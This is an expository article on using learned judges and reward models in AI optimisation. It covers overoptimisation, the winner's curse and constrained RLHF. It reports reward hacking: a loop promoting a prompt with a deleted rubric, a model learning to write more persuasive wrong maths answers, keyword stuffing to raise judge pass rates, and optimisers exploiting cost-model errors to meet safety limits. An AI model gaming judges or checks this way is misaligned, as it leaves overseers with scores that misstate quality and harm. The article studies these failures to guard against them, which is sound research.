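# Constrained optimisation with learned judges, external verifiers and human audits

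## Learned judges and why their scores are not enough

In constrained optimisation with learned judges, developers use one model's scores to search for improvements to an AI system and separate checks to decide which improvements to keep. A learned judge is a model that scores, ranks or criticises outputs. Developers use one when no formula for quality exists, as with a summary or a contract review, and paying people to grade every output would cost too much. They use its scores both to evaluate finished systems and to develop new ones. The second use causes problems because a search for high scores also finds outputs that the judge overrates.

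### Reward models and prompted judges

Learned judges come in two forms. A reward model is a language model with its last, text-producing layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. It learns from comparisons: an annotator sees a prompt x with two responses, y and y′, and marks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns scores r into the probability of such a preference:

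$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{\exp r(x,y)}{\exp r(x,y) + \exp r(x,y')}$$

The probability P that one response is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a lead of one point gives 73 per cent, and a lead of two gives 88 per cent. Training adjusts the model's weights to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is the sum of −log P over the recorded preferences (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, *Iterative Data Smoothing*, 2024). The preference labels are noisy. Annotators usually agree with each other 60 to 75 per cent of the time, according to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023).

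A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model that needs no further training. It receives an output and a rubric, a written list of criteria, and returns ratings that a program combines into one number. These ratings can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some outputs over others. On tasks with checkable answers, the reward can come from a verifier that marks each answer right or wrong. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes methods that replace this verifier with a rubric-prompted judge to turn a vague preference into a numerical reward.

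### The loop, and what it improves

The loop has the same parts with either kind of judge. A proposer produces a changed version of the system, called the candidate, and the judge scores or criticises it. An acceptance gate, a rule fixed beforehand, then determines whether the candidate replaces the incumbent, the version now in use. In the simplest loop, the gate picks whichever version the judge scores higher, so the judge's scores alone determine the outcome. Best-of-n sampling has only one step, in which a model writes n responses and a program returns the one with the top score. Reinforcement learning makes thousands of small weight updates, usually with no gate between them.

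Developers can use a fixed judge to improve another system, such as an agent that reviews contracts, or they can improve the judge itself. If a judge is too generous, a developer may have a second model rewrite its prompt, or may retrain its weights, until its ratings are closer to those of human experts. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on several months of using both approaches in production. Grading the judge requires a set of reference labels, an error measure, and code that extracts ratings from the judge's text. Faults in any of these distort the results, as the judge's own faults do when it grades another system.

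### Why search makes judge error worse than its average

Suppose that n candidates are equally good, and that the judge's score for each equals its true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation s. The judge is therefore unbiased, but the top score still exceeds that candidate's true quality by 1.54s on average when n is 10, by 2.51s when n is 100 and by 3.24s when n is 1,000. On a five-point scale with s at half a point, the best of 100 identical candidates looks about one and a quarter points better than it is. This happens because choosing the top score selects the largest error. Statisticians call this the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse, and *Valuing Winners* (2026) derives it from the convexity of the maximum, which implies that the expected value of the highest estimate is at least as high as the highest true mean.

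Real candidates differ in quality, so a high score is partly due to higher quality. If a score is the sum of quality X and error Z, and the two are independent and normal, the expected fraction of a score advantage that is due to quality is Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)). With equal variances, a candidate that scores two points above the average is, on average, one point better. Under this model, searching more candidates still improves expected quality, but by less than it raises the top score.

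A gate that accepts any measured gain does worse when most proposals are harmful. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a change that lowers quality by e, measured with noise of standard deviation e. About one in six such changes shows a gain and passes. The measurements for those that pass are too high by about 1.53e on average, so the gate records an average gain of about 0.5e for changes that lower quality by e.

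When a judge's errors are not independent noise, searching for the highest score can select a worthless option. Zhu and colleagues give an example with three options, where the first has a true reward of 1 and the other two have a true reward of 0. The training data compare options one and two a thousand times, but options one and three only once. Under the Bradley–Terry model, option three has a 27 per cent chance of winning that single comparison. If it wins, the training loss keeps falling as its score rises without limit, and an optimiser that trusts the scores picks it. A test on comparisons drawn in the same way would hardly ever include option three, so the judge would pass. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a similar case outside language models, in which an accurate model predicts an outcome close to the best attainable but the chosen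 action delivers nothing.

Average agreement with people is therefore a poor guide to how well a judge will work in an optimisation loop. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), a judge picked the best of four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference labels, but its picks captured only 21 per cent of the improvement that perfect picks would have made over random choice. Much of the correlation came from differences between prompts, which don't help in choosing among answers to the same prompt. Within a prompt the correlation was 0.27, and the judge gave tied scores to 67 per cent of pairs. Some of this loss is avoidable. In a best-of-two test, asking the judge to compare the responses directly raised the captured share from 21 to 61 per cent.

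### The deleted rubric

An early prototype of Wahi's judge-improving loop failed even though no subtle bias was involved. A language model rated codebases from 1 to 5 on qualities such as readability and robustness. The loop measured progress by mean absolute error, the average distance between the judge's ratings and human ratings of the same codebases. This error was 0.96, about one point on the scale. A second model rewrote the judge's instructions, a test program ran the judge again, and the gate kept the version with the lowest error.

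One rewrite replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder string. With no criteria to grade against, the judge returned prose that contained none of the expected rating fields. The test program could not parse it, and an error-handling branch silently filled in a rating of 3 on every dimension. These 3s were closer to the human average than the original judge's scattered 4s and 5s, so the mean absolute error fell to 0.92 and the gate promoted the broken prompt. Only a human audit of the loop's output caught the problem.

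An invented example makes the arithmetic plain. Let the human ratings of four codebases be 2, 3, 3 and 4, and let a judge that is one point too generous give 3, 4, 4 and 5. That judge orders the codebases perfectly and has an error of 1. A constant rating of 3 carries no information and has an error of 0.5. Every component in Wahi's loop did what its specification required, and a simple check that the output still contained ratings would have refused the candidate. (Wahi's tally of changes that automatic gates stopped also lists this incident, which conflicts with his detailed account of a promotion that a person caught.)

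The same project showed a more ordinary case of the selection effect. A judge prompt tuned on 15 code directories matched the reference ratings exactly on 80 per cent of them, but on 51.9 per cent of the full set of 54. If the 54 include the 15, as Wahi's description suggests, agreement on the other 39 was about 41 per cent. The labels may explain part of that drop, because engineers rated 15 directories by hand and a model calibrated on their ratings rated the rest.

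### Overoptimisation in reward models

Overoptimisation occurs when a judge's score rises while true quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human labels was too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold score during training.

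They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of outputs has moved from the starting model's. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the divergence, and α and β as fitted constants, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

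For best-of-n, the gold score therefore peaks at d = α/2β, and past d = α/β the optimised system is worse than the one it started from. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results at n up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

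Independent noise cannot explain the decline, because under the variance formula above quality never falls as the score rises. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to proxies that fail outside their training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training set, the proxy learns to reward length, and optimisation makes answers longer than is useful. Their set-up leaves out two other sources of error. It treats the gold model's labels as true by definition, which excludes any mismatch between labels and what people want. The language models of the time were also too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warned against extrapolating for that reason.

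A better judge moves the peak, but improving the judge takes much more training data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They found that the attainable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of training comparisons and K is the permitted divergence. By this formula alone, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by about 40 per cent. Their data clearly rule out growth proportional to M or √M, but for the smallest proxy they barely distinguish √log M from log M.

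Combining several reward models also helps. Coste and colleagues trained five from different random seeds, with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong, and scored each response by the lowest of the five scores or by their mean minus a penalty for disagreement. Both methods removed overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling. In reinforcement learning they reduced it, and adding a small penalty on divergence removed it. Taking the lowest score doesn't protect against errors when all the models overrate the same response. Prompted judges often share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with classifier-like ones and found that, on graded criteria, the two kinds agreed more with each other than with human labels. Passing doubtful verdicts from one kind to the other gained at most 2.7 points over the strongest single judge.

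### Prompted judges in closed loops

Studies from 2026 find the same divergence when the judge is a prompted model. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), systems trained against ordinary judges earned higher and higher rewards from the training judge, but their scores from a stronger reference judge eventually fell. Systems trained against judges that reason before scoring received considerably better scores from the reference judge, though it is also a learned judge.

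Arithmetic problems allow a firmer check because each has a known answer. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a judge without access to the answers. The share of solutions that the judge passed rose from 0.716 to 0.938, while the share that were correct went from 0.209 to 0.202. A frozen copy of the original judge approved 0.65 of the model's wrong solutions before training and 0.89 after one round, so the model had learned to write more persuasive mistakes. When the same algorithm and data were used with a reward for matching the true answer, accuracy rose by 0.03 and the judge's pass rate stayed flat, which shows that the inflation came from optimising against the judge. Wahi saw the same problem in production, where an optimiser found that a judge favoured certain keywords and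 wrapped every explanation in them. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the agent's precision in finding defects did not improve.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, Kim (2026) examined whether a judge can at least choose among existing candidates. In table recognition, a model receives an image of a table and writes HTML that reproduces it. A fixed formula called TEDS measures the output's similarity to a reference table from 0 to 1. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wrote a first version of each table. In each of seven rounds, the same model, acting as judge, scored the current version from 0 to 100 and listed its errors, and the generator then revised it. Kim did not use the reference tables in these rounds. The test covered 476 tables from financial reports (FinTabNet) and 272 from mixed documents (OmniDocBench).

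| Version kept out of the eight | Mean TEDS change from first version, FinTabNet | Same, OmniDocBench |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's top score, ties to the earliest | −0.0062 | +0.0072 |
| Judge's top score, ties to the latest | −0.0179 | +0.0052 |
| Judge's top score, ties at random | −0.0138 | +0.0056 |
| Random choice | −0.0143 | +0.0026 |
| Last version | −0.0200 | +0.0020 |
| Best by TEDS (needs the reference) | +0.0186 | +0.0260 |

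Better versions existed in both sets, but the judge's choice was worse than never revising on FinTabNet and recovered at most 28 per cent of the available gain on OmniDocBench. The judge gave equal scores to 49.1 and 37.5 per cent of pairs of differing outputs, respectively. Breaking ties in favour of the earliest version makes the judge look skilful on FinTabNet, but only because quality tended to fall with each revision. A more cautious gate replaced the current version only when the judge's score rose by a set margin. On FinTabNet, this gate still lowered average quality at margins of up to 40 points and accepted no revisions at margins of 60 or more. On OmniDocBench, a margin of 20 recovered 44.5 per cent of the gain, but Kim picked that margin after seeing the results.

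Some individual tables also got much worse, which the averages did not show. On OmniDocBench the mean hardly changed between the first version and the last, but 4.4 per cent of tables lost more than 0.10 TEDS. On FinTabNet, 11.8 per cent did. Open-ended instructions to improve led the generator to rewrite structure that was already right. The judge's criticism was not the main cause, since a control run without it on 99 tables degraded just as much. In a separate run without feedback, telling the generator to preserve structure reduced the share of tables with such losses on FinTabNet from 3.6 to 0.8 per cent. On OmniDocBench the share fell from 2.2 to 0.7 per cent, but this difference could be due to chance.

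Kim's result has limits. TEDS rewards the reference set's formatting conventions, so some of the judge's apparent errors are disagreements about convention. In a smaller trial with five other generators, the weakest one improved by about 0.09 over the loop, and for that generator the judge did choose better than chance. Judge scores can help when a generator has much room to improve, but a developer needs labelled examples to know how much room there is.

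The remedy is to use the judge for advice and base acceptance on other checks. The judge still ranks candidates and explains their failures, which mechanical rules do poorly. Acceptance depends on external verifiers that are independent of the judge and that it cannot overrule, limits on the rate of severe errors (kinds named in advance as unacceptable), and human audits. If no candidate passes, the incumbent stays. Wahi's PROCTOR system ranks the checks above the judge in this way, so a mechanical rejection stands even when a model has approved the change. The checks also need protection from the proposer, because an optimiser that can make repeated attempts against a check will learn its errors as readily as it learned the judge's.

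## Maximising a judge's score under constraints

A developer can apply limits on harm while searching for a better system, as well as when deciding whether to accept one. The developer then maximises the judge's score only among systems whose average measured harm stays below a set limit. Optimisation theory has standard tools for such problems, and researchers began applying them to language models in 2023.

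### The constrained objective

A policy π is the rule that gives each response y to a prompt x its probability π(y | x). A judge assigns the response a score r(x, y), and for each kind of harm j a cost function assigns it a cost c_j(x, y). The developer sets a limit b_j on each average cost and solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c_j(x,y)] \le b_j \ \text{ for every } j$$

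The averages are over prompts from the intended use and responses drawn from π. If a cost is 1 for a severe error and 0 otherwise, its average is the severe-error rate, and b is the risk limit α. Such a limit is usually called an expected safety constraint, as in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024).

The KL term holds the system near a reference model π_ref, usually the version from before this round of training. Its definition is

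$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same. A system that drops half of the reference model's responses and produces the rest twice as often has a divergence of log 2, or about 0.69. The weight β is the gain in score needed to offset one unit of divergence.

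The same form can be used to improve a judge. In that case, r measures the candidate judge's agreement with reference labels, and c marks each severe error the judge misses.

A developer could also maximise r − νc with a fixed weight ν and no limit on c. A large enough gain in score could then outweigh any number of severe errors. A constraint instead fixes the permitted amount of harm, and the optimisation determines the weight. No gain in score justifies exceeding the limit, and reducing harm further below it does not improve the objective. A fixed weight also depends on the judge's scale. If a new judge doubles every score, ν must double to keep the same trade-off, but a 1 per cent limit does not need to change.

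### From a limit to a price

The usual way to solve the problem turns each limit into a price. With a single constraint, and leaving out the KL term for now, the Lagrangian is

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}[r] - \lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[c] - b), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

The number λ is the Lagrange multiplier. Suppose the developer picks π, and an opponent then picks λ to make L as small as possible. If π exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive and the opponent can lower L indefinitely by increasing λ. If π is within the limit, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, and L equals the average score. A developer who maximises L against this opponent therefore solves the original problem.

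Reversing the order makes the problem easier to compute. For a fixed λ, let g(λ) be the highest value of L that any policy reaches. Each g(λ) is at least as high as the best permitted score, because the bracket is negative or zero for any policy within the limit, so L is at least that policy's score. The lowest of these upper bounds equals the best permitted score if the developer can mix policies and at least one policy meets the limit with room to spare (Slater's condition).

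The slope of g at λ is b − E[c], with E[c] taken for the policy that is best at that λ. When this policy is over the limit the slope is negative, so a higher λ brings g closer to its minimum. This gives the primal-dual method, which alternates between two updates. With θ for the model's weights, J_r and J_c for its average score and cost, and η for step sizes, they are

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta_\theta \nabla_\theta\big[J_r(\theta_t) - \lambda_t J_c(\theta_t)\big], \qquad \lambda_{t+1} = \max\big(0,\ \lambda_t + \eta_\lambda\,(J_c(\theta_{t+1}) - b)\big)$$

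The first update improves the model using the current multiplier. The second raises the multiplier while the model is over the limit and lowers it while the model is under. The multiplier is the number of points of judge score deducted for each unit of violation. At the solution, it is also the rate at which the best attainable score would rise if the developer relaxed the limit. If meeting the limit doesn't lower the best attainable score, the multiplier is zero.

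### Two policies and a limit of 1 per cent

Suppose policy A scores 10 on average and makes severe errors in 4 per cent of its outputs, policy B scores 7 and makes none, and the limit on severe errors is 1 per cent. A system that uses A for a fraction p of requests and B for the rest scores 7 + 3p on average and makes severe errors at a rate of 0.04p. The limit therefore caps p at 0.25, which gives an average score of 7.75.

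The Lagrangian gives the same answer. With multiplier λ, its value is 10 − 0.03λ for policy A and 7 + 0.01λ for policy B. Both equal 7.75 at λ = 75. A multiplier of 75 points per unit of error rate is 0.75 points per percentage point, and raising the limit from 1 to 2 per cent does raise the best score by 0.75 points, to 8.50.

When the multiplier is just below 75, though, the optimiser picks A for every request, and just above 75 it picks B. At exactly 75 the two options tie, so nothing pushes the optimiser towards using A for a quarter of requests. Suppose the multiplier starts at 74.5 with a step size of 100. The optimiser picks A, whose error rate is 0.03 over the limit, and the multiplier rises to 77.5. The optimiser then picks B three times in a row, each time 0.01 under the limit, which brings the multiplier back to 74.5, and the cycle repeats. Over the whole cycle A runs a quarter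 of the time and the error rate averages exactly 1 per cent, but no single version has the right mix, so a developer who stops training gets either four times the permitted errors or a score of 7.

Even the ideal mixture sends one request in four to A, and each of those carries the same 4 per cent risk as before the limit. If medical questions made up a quarter of the traffic, A could answer all of them and the average would still be 1 per cent. Constraints on the tail of the cost distribution address this directly by limiting the worst outcomes instead of the mean.

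### Safe RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model against a reward model fitted to people's preferences. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) added a cost model and a constraint. The same group had tried an adaptive multiplier some months earlier in *BeaverTails* (2023), which introduced a data set with separate labels for helpfulness and harm.

In *Safe RLHF*, crowdworkers first marked each answer as safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, and unsafe otherwise. They then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed with each other more often when they judged helpfulness (69.0 per cent) and safety (66.5 per cent) separately than when they gave one overall preference (61.7 per cent).

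The cost model C learned from both the harm rankings and the safety labels. With y_w as the more harmful answer of a pair, y_l as the less harmful one, s = +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one, and σ as the logistic function, its training loss was

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(C(y_w) - C(y_l))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(s_w C(y_w)) + \log\sigma(s_l C(y_l))\big]$$

The first term ranks answers by harm. The second pushes the scores of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it, so that zero marks the boundary.

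Dai and colleagues wanted to require a cost of at most zero for every response. That is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they applied the limit to the average cost plus an adjustable margin. This requirement is weaker than it seems, because the cost is a graded score rather than a count of errors, and negative costs can offset positive ones. If nine responses cost −1 each and a tenth costs +8, the average is −0.1. With the margin at zero, the system satisfies the constraint even though one response in ten is unsafe.

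For the multiplier they used a variant of the update above. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that take images as input, writes it as

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1} = \ln\lambda_k + \eta\,\lambda_k\,J_C(\theta_k)$$

Working with the logarithm of λ keeps λ positive. Dividing the training loss by 1 + λ keeps a large λ from also making the training steps larger. A moving average of recent cost scores serves as the estimate of J_C.

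Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of training on Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model. From the second round on, researchers attacked the current model to find prompts that still produced harmful responses, and crowdworkers labelled the new responses. On the evaluation prompts, the share of responses that crowdworkers marked harmful fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent. People who compared the models' responses also judged the final model more helpful than the original, by 364 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players.

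They also trained models with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. In GPT-4's comparisons, models with weights of 0.5 and below or 5 and above sacrificed one goal for the other, and those with weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than the model trained with the adaptive multiplier. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the final multiplier should do about as well. The adaptive multiplier's advantage may therefore be that it finds a good weight within one training run, while a grid of seven values can miss it.

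### Putting a ceiling on the judge's score

A constraint can also apply to the reward itself. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) studied systems that add up several reward models, each for a different aspect of quality. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, each reward model is a useful guide only up to a threshold score, beyond which true quality falls. Moskovitz and colleagues found that correlations between the reward models shift these thresholds considerably, so a threshold measured for one model alone may be wrong for the combination.

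The constraint keeps each component of the score from passing its threshold. In the Lagrangian, the threshold on component i changes its weight from 1 to 1 − μ_i, where μ_i is the multiplier for that threshold. As a component reaches its threshold, μ_i rises and the training signal from that component weakens. The multipliers therefore replace the weights that a developer would otherwise tune by hand.

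This prevents overoptimisation only if the thresholds are right. The reward model's score cannot be used to set them, because it keeps rising past the point where it is useful. Moskovitz and colleagues also give a procedure that searches for the thresholds during a single training run. Any such search needs a measure of true quality from outside the reward models.

### Updates that settle down

Part of the jumping between A and B comes from leaving out the KL term. With that term, the best policy at price λ has a closed form. It multiplies the reference probability of each response by a factor that grows with r − λc, then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

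$$\pi_\lambda \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}\; e^{(r-\lambda c)/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference system splits requests evenly between options A and B, and β is 1. The share of A now falls smoothly as λ rises, reaching one quarter when λ is about 102. A single value of λ therefore gives the right mixture, though the pull towards an even split has raised that value above 75.

Training can still circle the solution without reaching it. In *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) explain why with a simple game. One player changes x to raise the product xy, and the other changes y to lower it. The solution is x = y = 0. If both players take gradient steps of size η, each round multiplies their distance from the solution by √(1 + η²). With η = 0.1, they are about 145 times further away after 1,000 rounds. The model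 and the multiplier interact similarly, because each responds to the other's previous value. Older convergence theorems apply to the average of all the versions produced during training. Developers don't deploy that average, because averaging the weights of large networks does not average their behaviour.

Li and colleagues use optimistic updates, in which each side predicts the other's next move, then corrects its own step. In their language-model experiments, the multiplier moves along 2g_t − g_{t−1}, where g_t is the latest gradient. If the violation was 0.03 one step ago and is 0.02 now, the multiplier moves as though the violation were 0.01. The multiplier therefore stops rising before the violation is gone, which damps the oscillation.

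They prove that, with suitable step sizes, the distance of the current policy and multiplier from the solution shrinks by at least a constant factor each round. The proof assumes Slater's condition, bounded rewards and a reference model that gives every possible response a probability of at least p_min > 0. For a neural network, which cannot represent every policy, they add smoothness conditions and show convergence to a neighbourhood of the best policy the network can represent, with a radius that depends on the error in each update and on p_min. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of 100 tokens, p_min cannot exceed about 10⁻⁴⁷⁰, so the theorem is better evidence that the circling can be stopped than that training will reach any given accuracy.

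In a two-response example similar to the case of A and B, one response has reward 1 and safety score −0.7, and the other has reward 0 and safety score 0.3. The average safety score must not be negative, so the first response's share can be at most 30 per cent, which is also its share under the reference policy. With β at 0.05, the standard updates kept oscillating, while the optimistic updates converged.

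Li and colleagues then trained Alpaca-7B on about 27,000 prompts, using the reward and cost models released with *Safe RLHF*. They chose large step sizes to make the standard method unstable. The optimistic version met the constraint and kept competitive rewards, while the standard version ended with worse safety scores. The same two learned models supplied the training signal and the evaluation, so the experiment supports the claim about stability but gives no independent evidence of safer outputs.

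### A fixed penalty

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, stop updating the multiplier altogether. Their method, CS-RLHF, maximises

$$J_r(\theta) - \lambda \max\big(0,\ J_c(\theta) - b\big)$$

with a constant λ. The penalty applies only above the limit, and being under the limit earns no credit. In the A/B example, the objective for a share p of A is 7 + 3p − λ max(0, 0.04p − 0.01). Below a quarter it rises by 3 per unit of p, and above a quarter it changes by 3 − 0.04λ. Any λ above 75 therefore makes one quarter the best share, and the developer needs only a penalty that is high enough. If λ is too low, the optimiser goes all the way to A.

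By the method's theorem, if no reward exceeds R_max in absolute value and λ is at least R_max/ε, the best policy under the penalty scores at least as well as the best permitted policy and exceeds the limit by at most ε. The proof uses the fact that the permitted policy incurs no penalty, so a policy whose penalty outweighs any reward it could gain over the permitted one can't be the maximiser. As written, the proof tacitly assumes that the permitted policy has a non-negative average reward. Without that assumption, the same argument works with 2R_max in place of R_max.

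The guarantee is looser than the example suggests. With R_max = 10 and a tolerance of a tenth of a percentage point, the theorem requires λ = 10,000, although any value above 75 would work in the example. The theorem also applies to the true maximiser, which gradient training of a neural network may not find. Pandit and colleagues use a moderate λ chosen by experiment. At λ = 30, their cost model classed all the plotted responses as safe, but many lost much of their helpfulness score. When the multiplier varied between 3 and 10, about half of the unsafe responses to jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) stayed unsafe. As Pandit and colleagues acknowledge, the constraint still applies to the average, so "certifiable" in the title refers to this theorem and not to a test of individual outputs or held-out data.

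CS-RLHF also replaces the cost model. A set of k responses yields k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k safety labels, so the ranking term in the *Safe RLHF* loss can outweigh the labels. Pandit and colleagues calculate that with about five responses, a safe answer can get a positive cost merely because people judged another one safer. They trained their own cost model on 2,500 responses that people had labelled safe or unsafe, with no rankings.

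Human judges compared the resulting system with Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts. With ties counted as half a win, its win rate was 59 per cent for harmlessness and 54 per cent for helpfulness. The system differs from Safe RLHF in both its cost model and its penalty, so it is unclear from this comparison which change helped. Pandit and colleagues leave that question to later work.

### Setting the price after training

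Developers can apply the same price without retraining. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, leave the model frozen, sample several responses to each prompt and return the one with the highest r − λc. Only λ remains to be found. Substituting the closed-form policy into the Lagrangian gives

$$g(\lambda) = \lambda b + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\, e^{(r-\lambda c)/\beta}\Big]$$

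The slope of this function is b − E[c] under π_λ, and its second derivative is the average variance of the cost divided by β, which is never negative. Average cost therefore never rises as λ rises, and a binary search finds the λ at which average cost equals the limit b. The search adjusts only λ and trains no weights, so it does not oscillate.

Chittepu and colleagues calibrated λ on 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each. For Llama-3.2-3B, choosing the best of 20 responses, they obtained these prices:

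| Limit on average cost | Multiplier | Average cost reached |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.503 |
| −3.50 | 0.066 | −3.641 |
| −4.00 | 0.605 | −4.131 |
| −4.25 | 1.662 | −4.376 |
| −4.50 | 17.373 | −4.519 |
| −5.00 | no solution | |

A limit of −3 has no effect, because the unpenalised choice already meets it. Tightening the limit from −4.25 to −4.50 raises the multiplier tenfold, and at −5 the model doesn't produce enough low-cost responses to choose from. A developer who sees the multiplier rise this sharply knows that the limit is close to the lowest the system can meet.

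Chittepu and colleagues also bound the error in the estimated multiplier. The bound shrinks as the number of prompts and the number K of responses per prompt grow, but its constants grow exponentially with the range of the scores divided by β. If the largest possible net score is five times β, the term for K is about 240 million times the largest cost, divided by √K. The support for using 20 responses therefore comes from the experiments, not the theorem. The estimated multiplier also becomes less reliable as the prompts in later use differ more from the calibration prompts. It has its exact meaning only when the method ranks complete responses; for methods that steer the text token by token, Chittepu and colleagues call it a heuristic.

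Separate reward and cost models from the *Safe RLHF* project showed the expected trade-off between helpfulness and harm as λ rose, with fully trained Safe RLHF still ahead overall. Ratings from GPT-4o-mini, used as a prompted judge, hardly differed between λ = 0, the calibrated 0.6 and a much stricter 2.0. Chittepu and colleagues think this judge treats helpfulness and harmlessness as one quality, since its ratings of the two correlate at 0.73, against 0.13 for the learned models. The cost model may also be responding to differences that matter little to people. Only human labels could settle which explanation is right.

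These methods limit only an average. Pandit and colleagues choose among samples more strictly, by subtracting λ max(0, c − b) from each candidate's score. If at least one candidate is within the limit and λ is at least R_max/ε, the chosen response exceeds the limit by no more than ε, again assuming that the permitted candidate's reward isn't negative. They report that more than 90 per cent of responses were safe with ten candidates, compared with 60 per cent for Safe RLHF. If every candidate is over the limit, the rule still returns one of them unless the developer adds an option to refuse.

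### When the cost score is wrong

The main objection to all the methods above is that the cost usually comes from another learned judge, so the optimiser can satisfy the constraint by exploiting that judge's errors. Suppose the cost model in the A/B example detects only one in four of A's severe errors. A's measured error rate is then 1 per cent, which is within the limit. The multiplier falls to zero and the system uses A for everything, giving a score of 10 and a true error rate of four times the limit.

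A search for high scores selects overrated outputs, and a search for low costs likewise selects outputs whose harm the cost model underrates. A larger multiplier λ strengthens the second effect, because the net score r − λc multiplies any error in the cost by λ. At the multiplier of 17.4 in the table above, the ranking depends mostly on the cost model, including its mistakes. Tightening the limit raises λ and so gives those mistakes more weight.

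These errors can be large. The first cost model in *Safe RLHF* correctly classified 95.6 per cent of test responses as safe or unsafe. After researchers began adding attack prompts, accuracy was 84.5 per cent for the second model and 85.9 per cent for the third. Pandit and colleagues used their own cost model and the one from *Safe RLHF* to score the same 1,000 responses from the Safe RLHF system. Their model passed 786 and the *Safe RLHF* model passed 94, so whether a system meets the safety constraint depends heavily on who trained the cost model. Pandit and colleagues' model passed 898 of 1,000 responses from the system trained against it, but human experts judged 56 of those 898 (6.2 per cent) unsafe.

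One remedy is to keep the system to responses that the learned judges score accurately. The KL penalty does this crudely, because it measures distance from the reference model rather than from the judge's training data. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, model which tokens could plausibly come next in the reward model's training data. They call a response unsupported if it contains any other token. Their reward model agreed with a stronger gold model on 75.9 per cent of comparisons that involved supported responses and on 58.1 per cent of those that involved unsupported ones. Unsupported responses also became more common as ordinary training went on. Their method gives unsupported tokens the lowest possible value and leaves other tokens' values unchanged. A cost model could similarly treat every unsupported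 response as harmful. This would not correct errors on supported responses, where the reward model still disagreed with the gold model on about one comparison in four.

Another approach is to use pessimistic estimates. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) attributes overoptimisation to uncertainty about the reward and proposes optimising against an adversarially chosen reward model. The equivalent for costs is to train several cost models and use the highest estimate, much as Coste and colleagues used the lowest of several rewards. Both methods miss errors that all the models share.

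Developers can also retrain the cost model as the system changes. *Safe RLHF* did this over repeated rounds, in which people labelled the current model's responses, including those elicited by attacks. Each round corrects errors that the previous one exposed, but further optimisation can then expose new ones.

These replies make the cost model harder to exploit, but they don't measure how often the final system does harm. The 2.45 per cent figure for Safe RLHF is better evidence of that than any satisfied constraint, because people labelled the finished model's responses. A later method, HC-RLHF, replaces the limit on average cost with a guarantee that holds with high confidence. If the costs used to test that guarantee come from the learned model that guided training, passing the test shows only that the system satisfies that model, however many examples are used.

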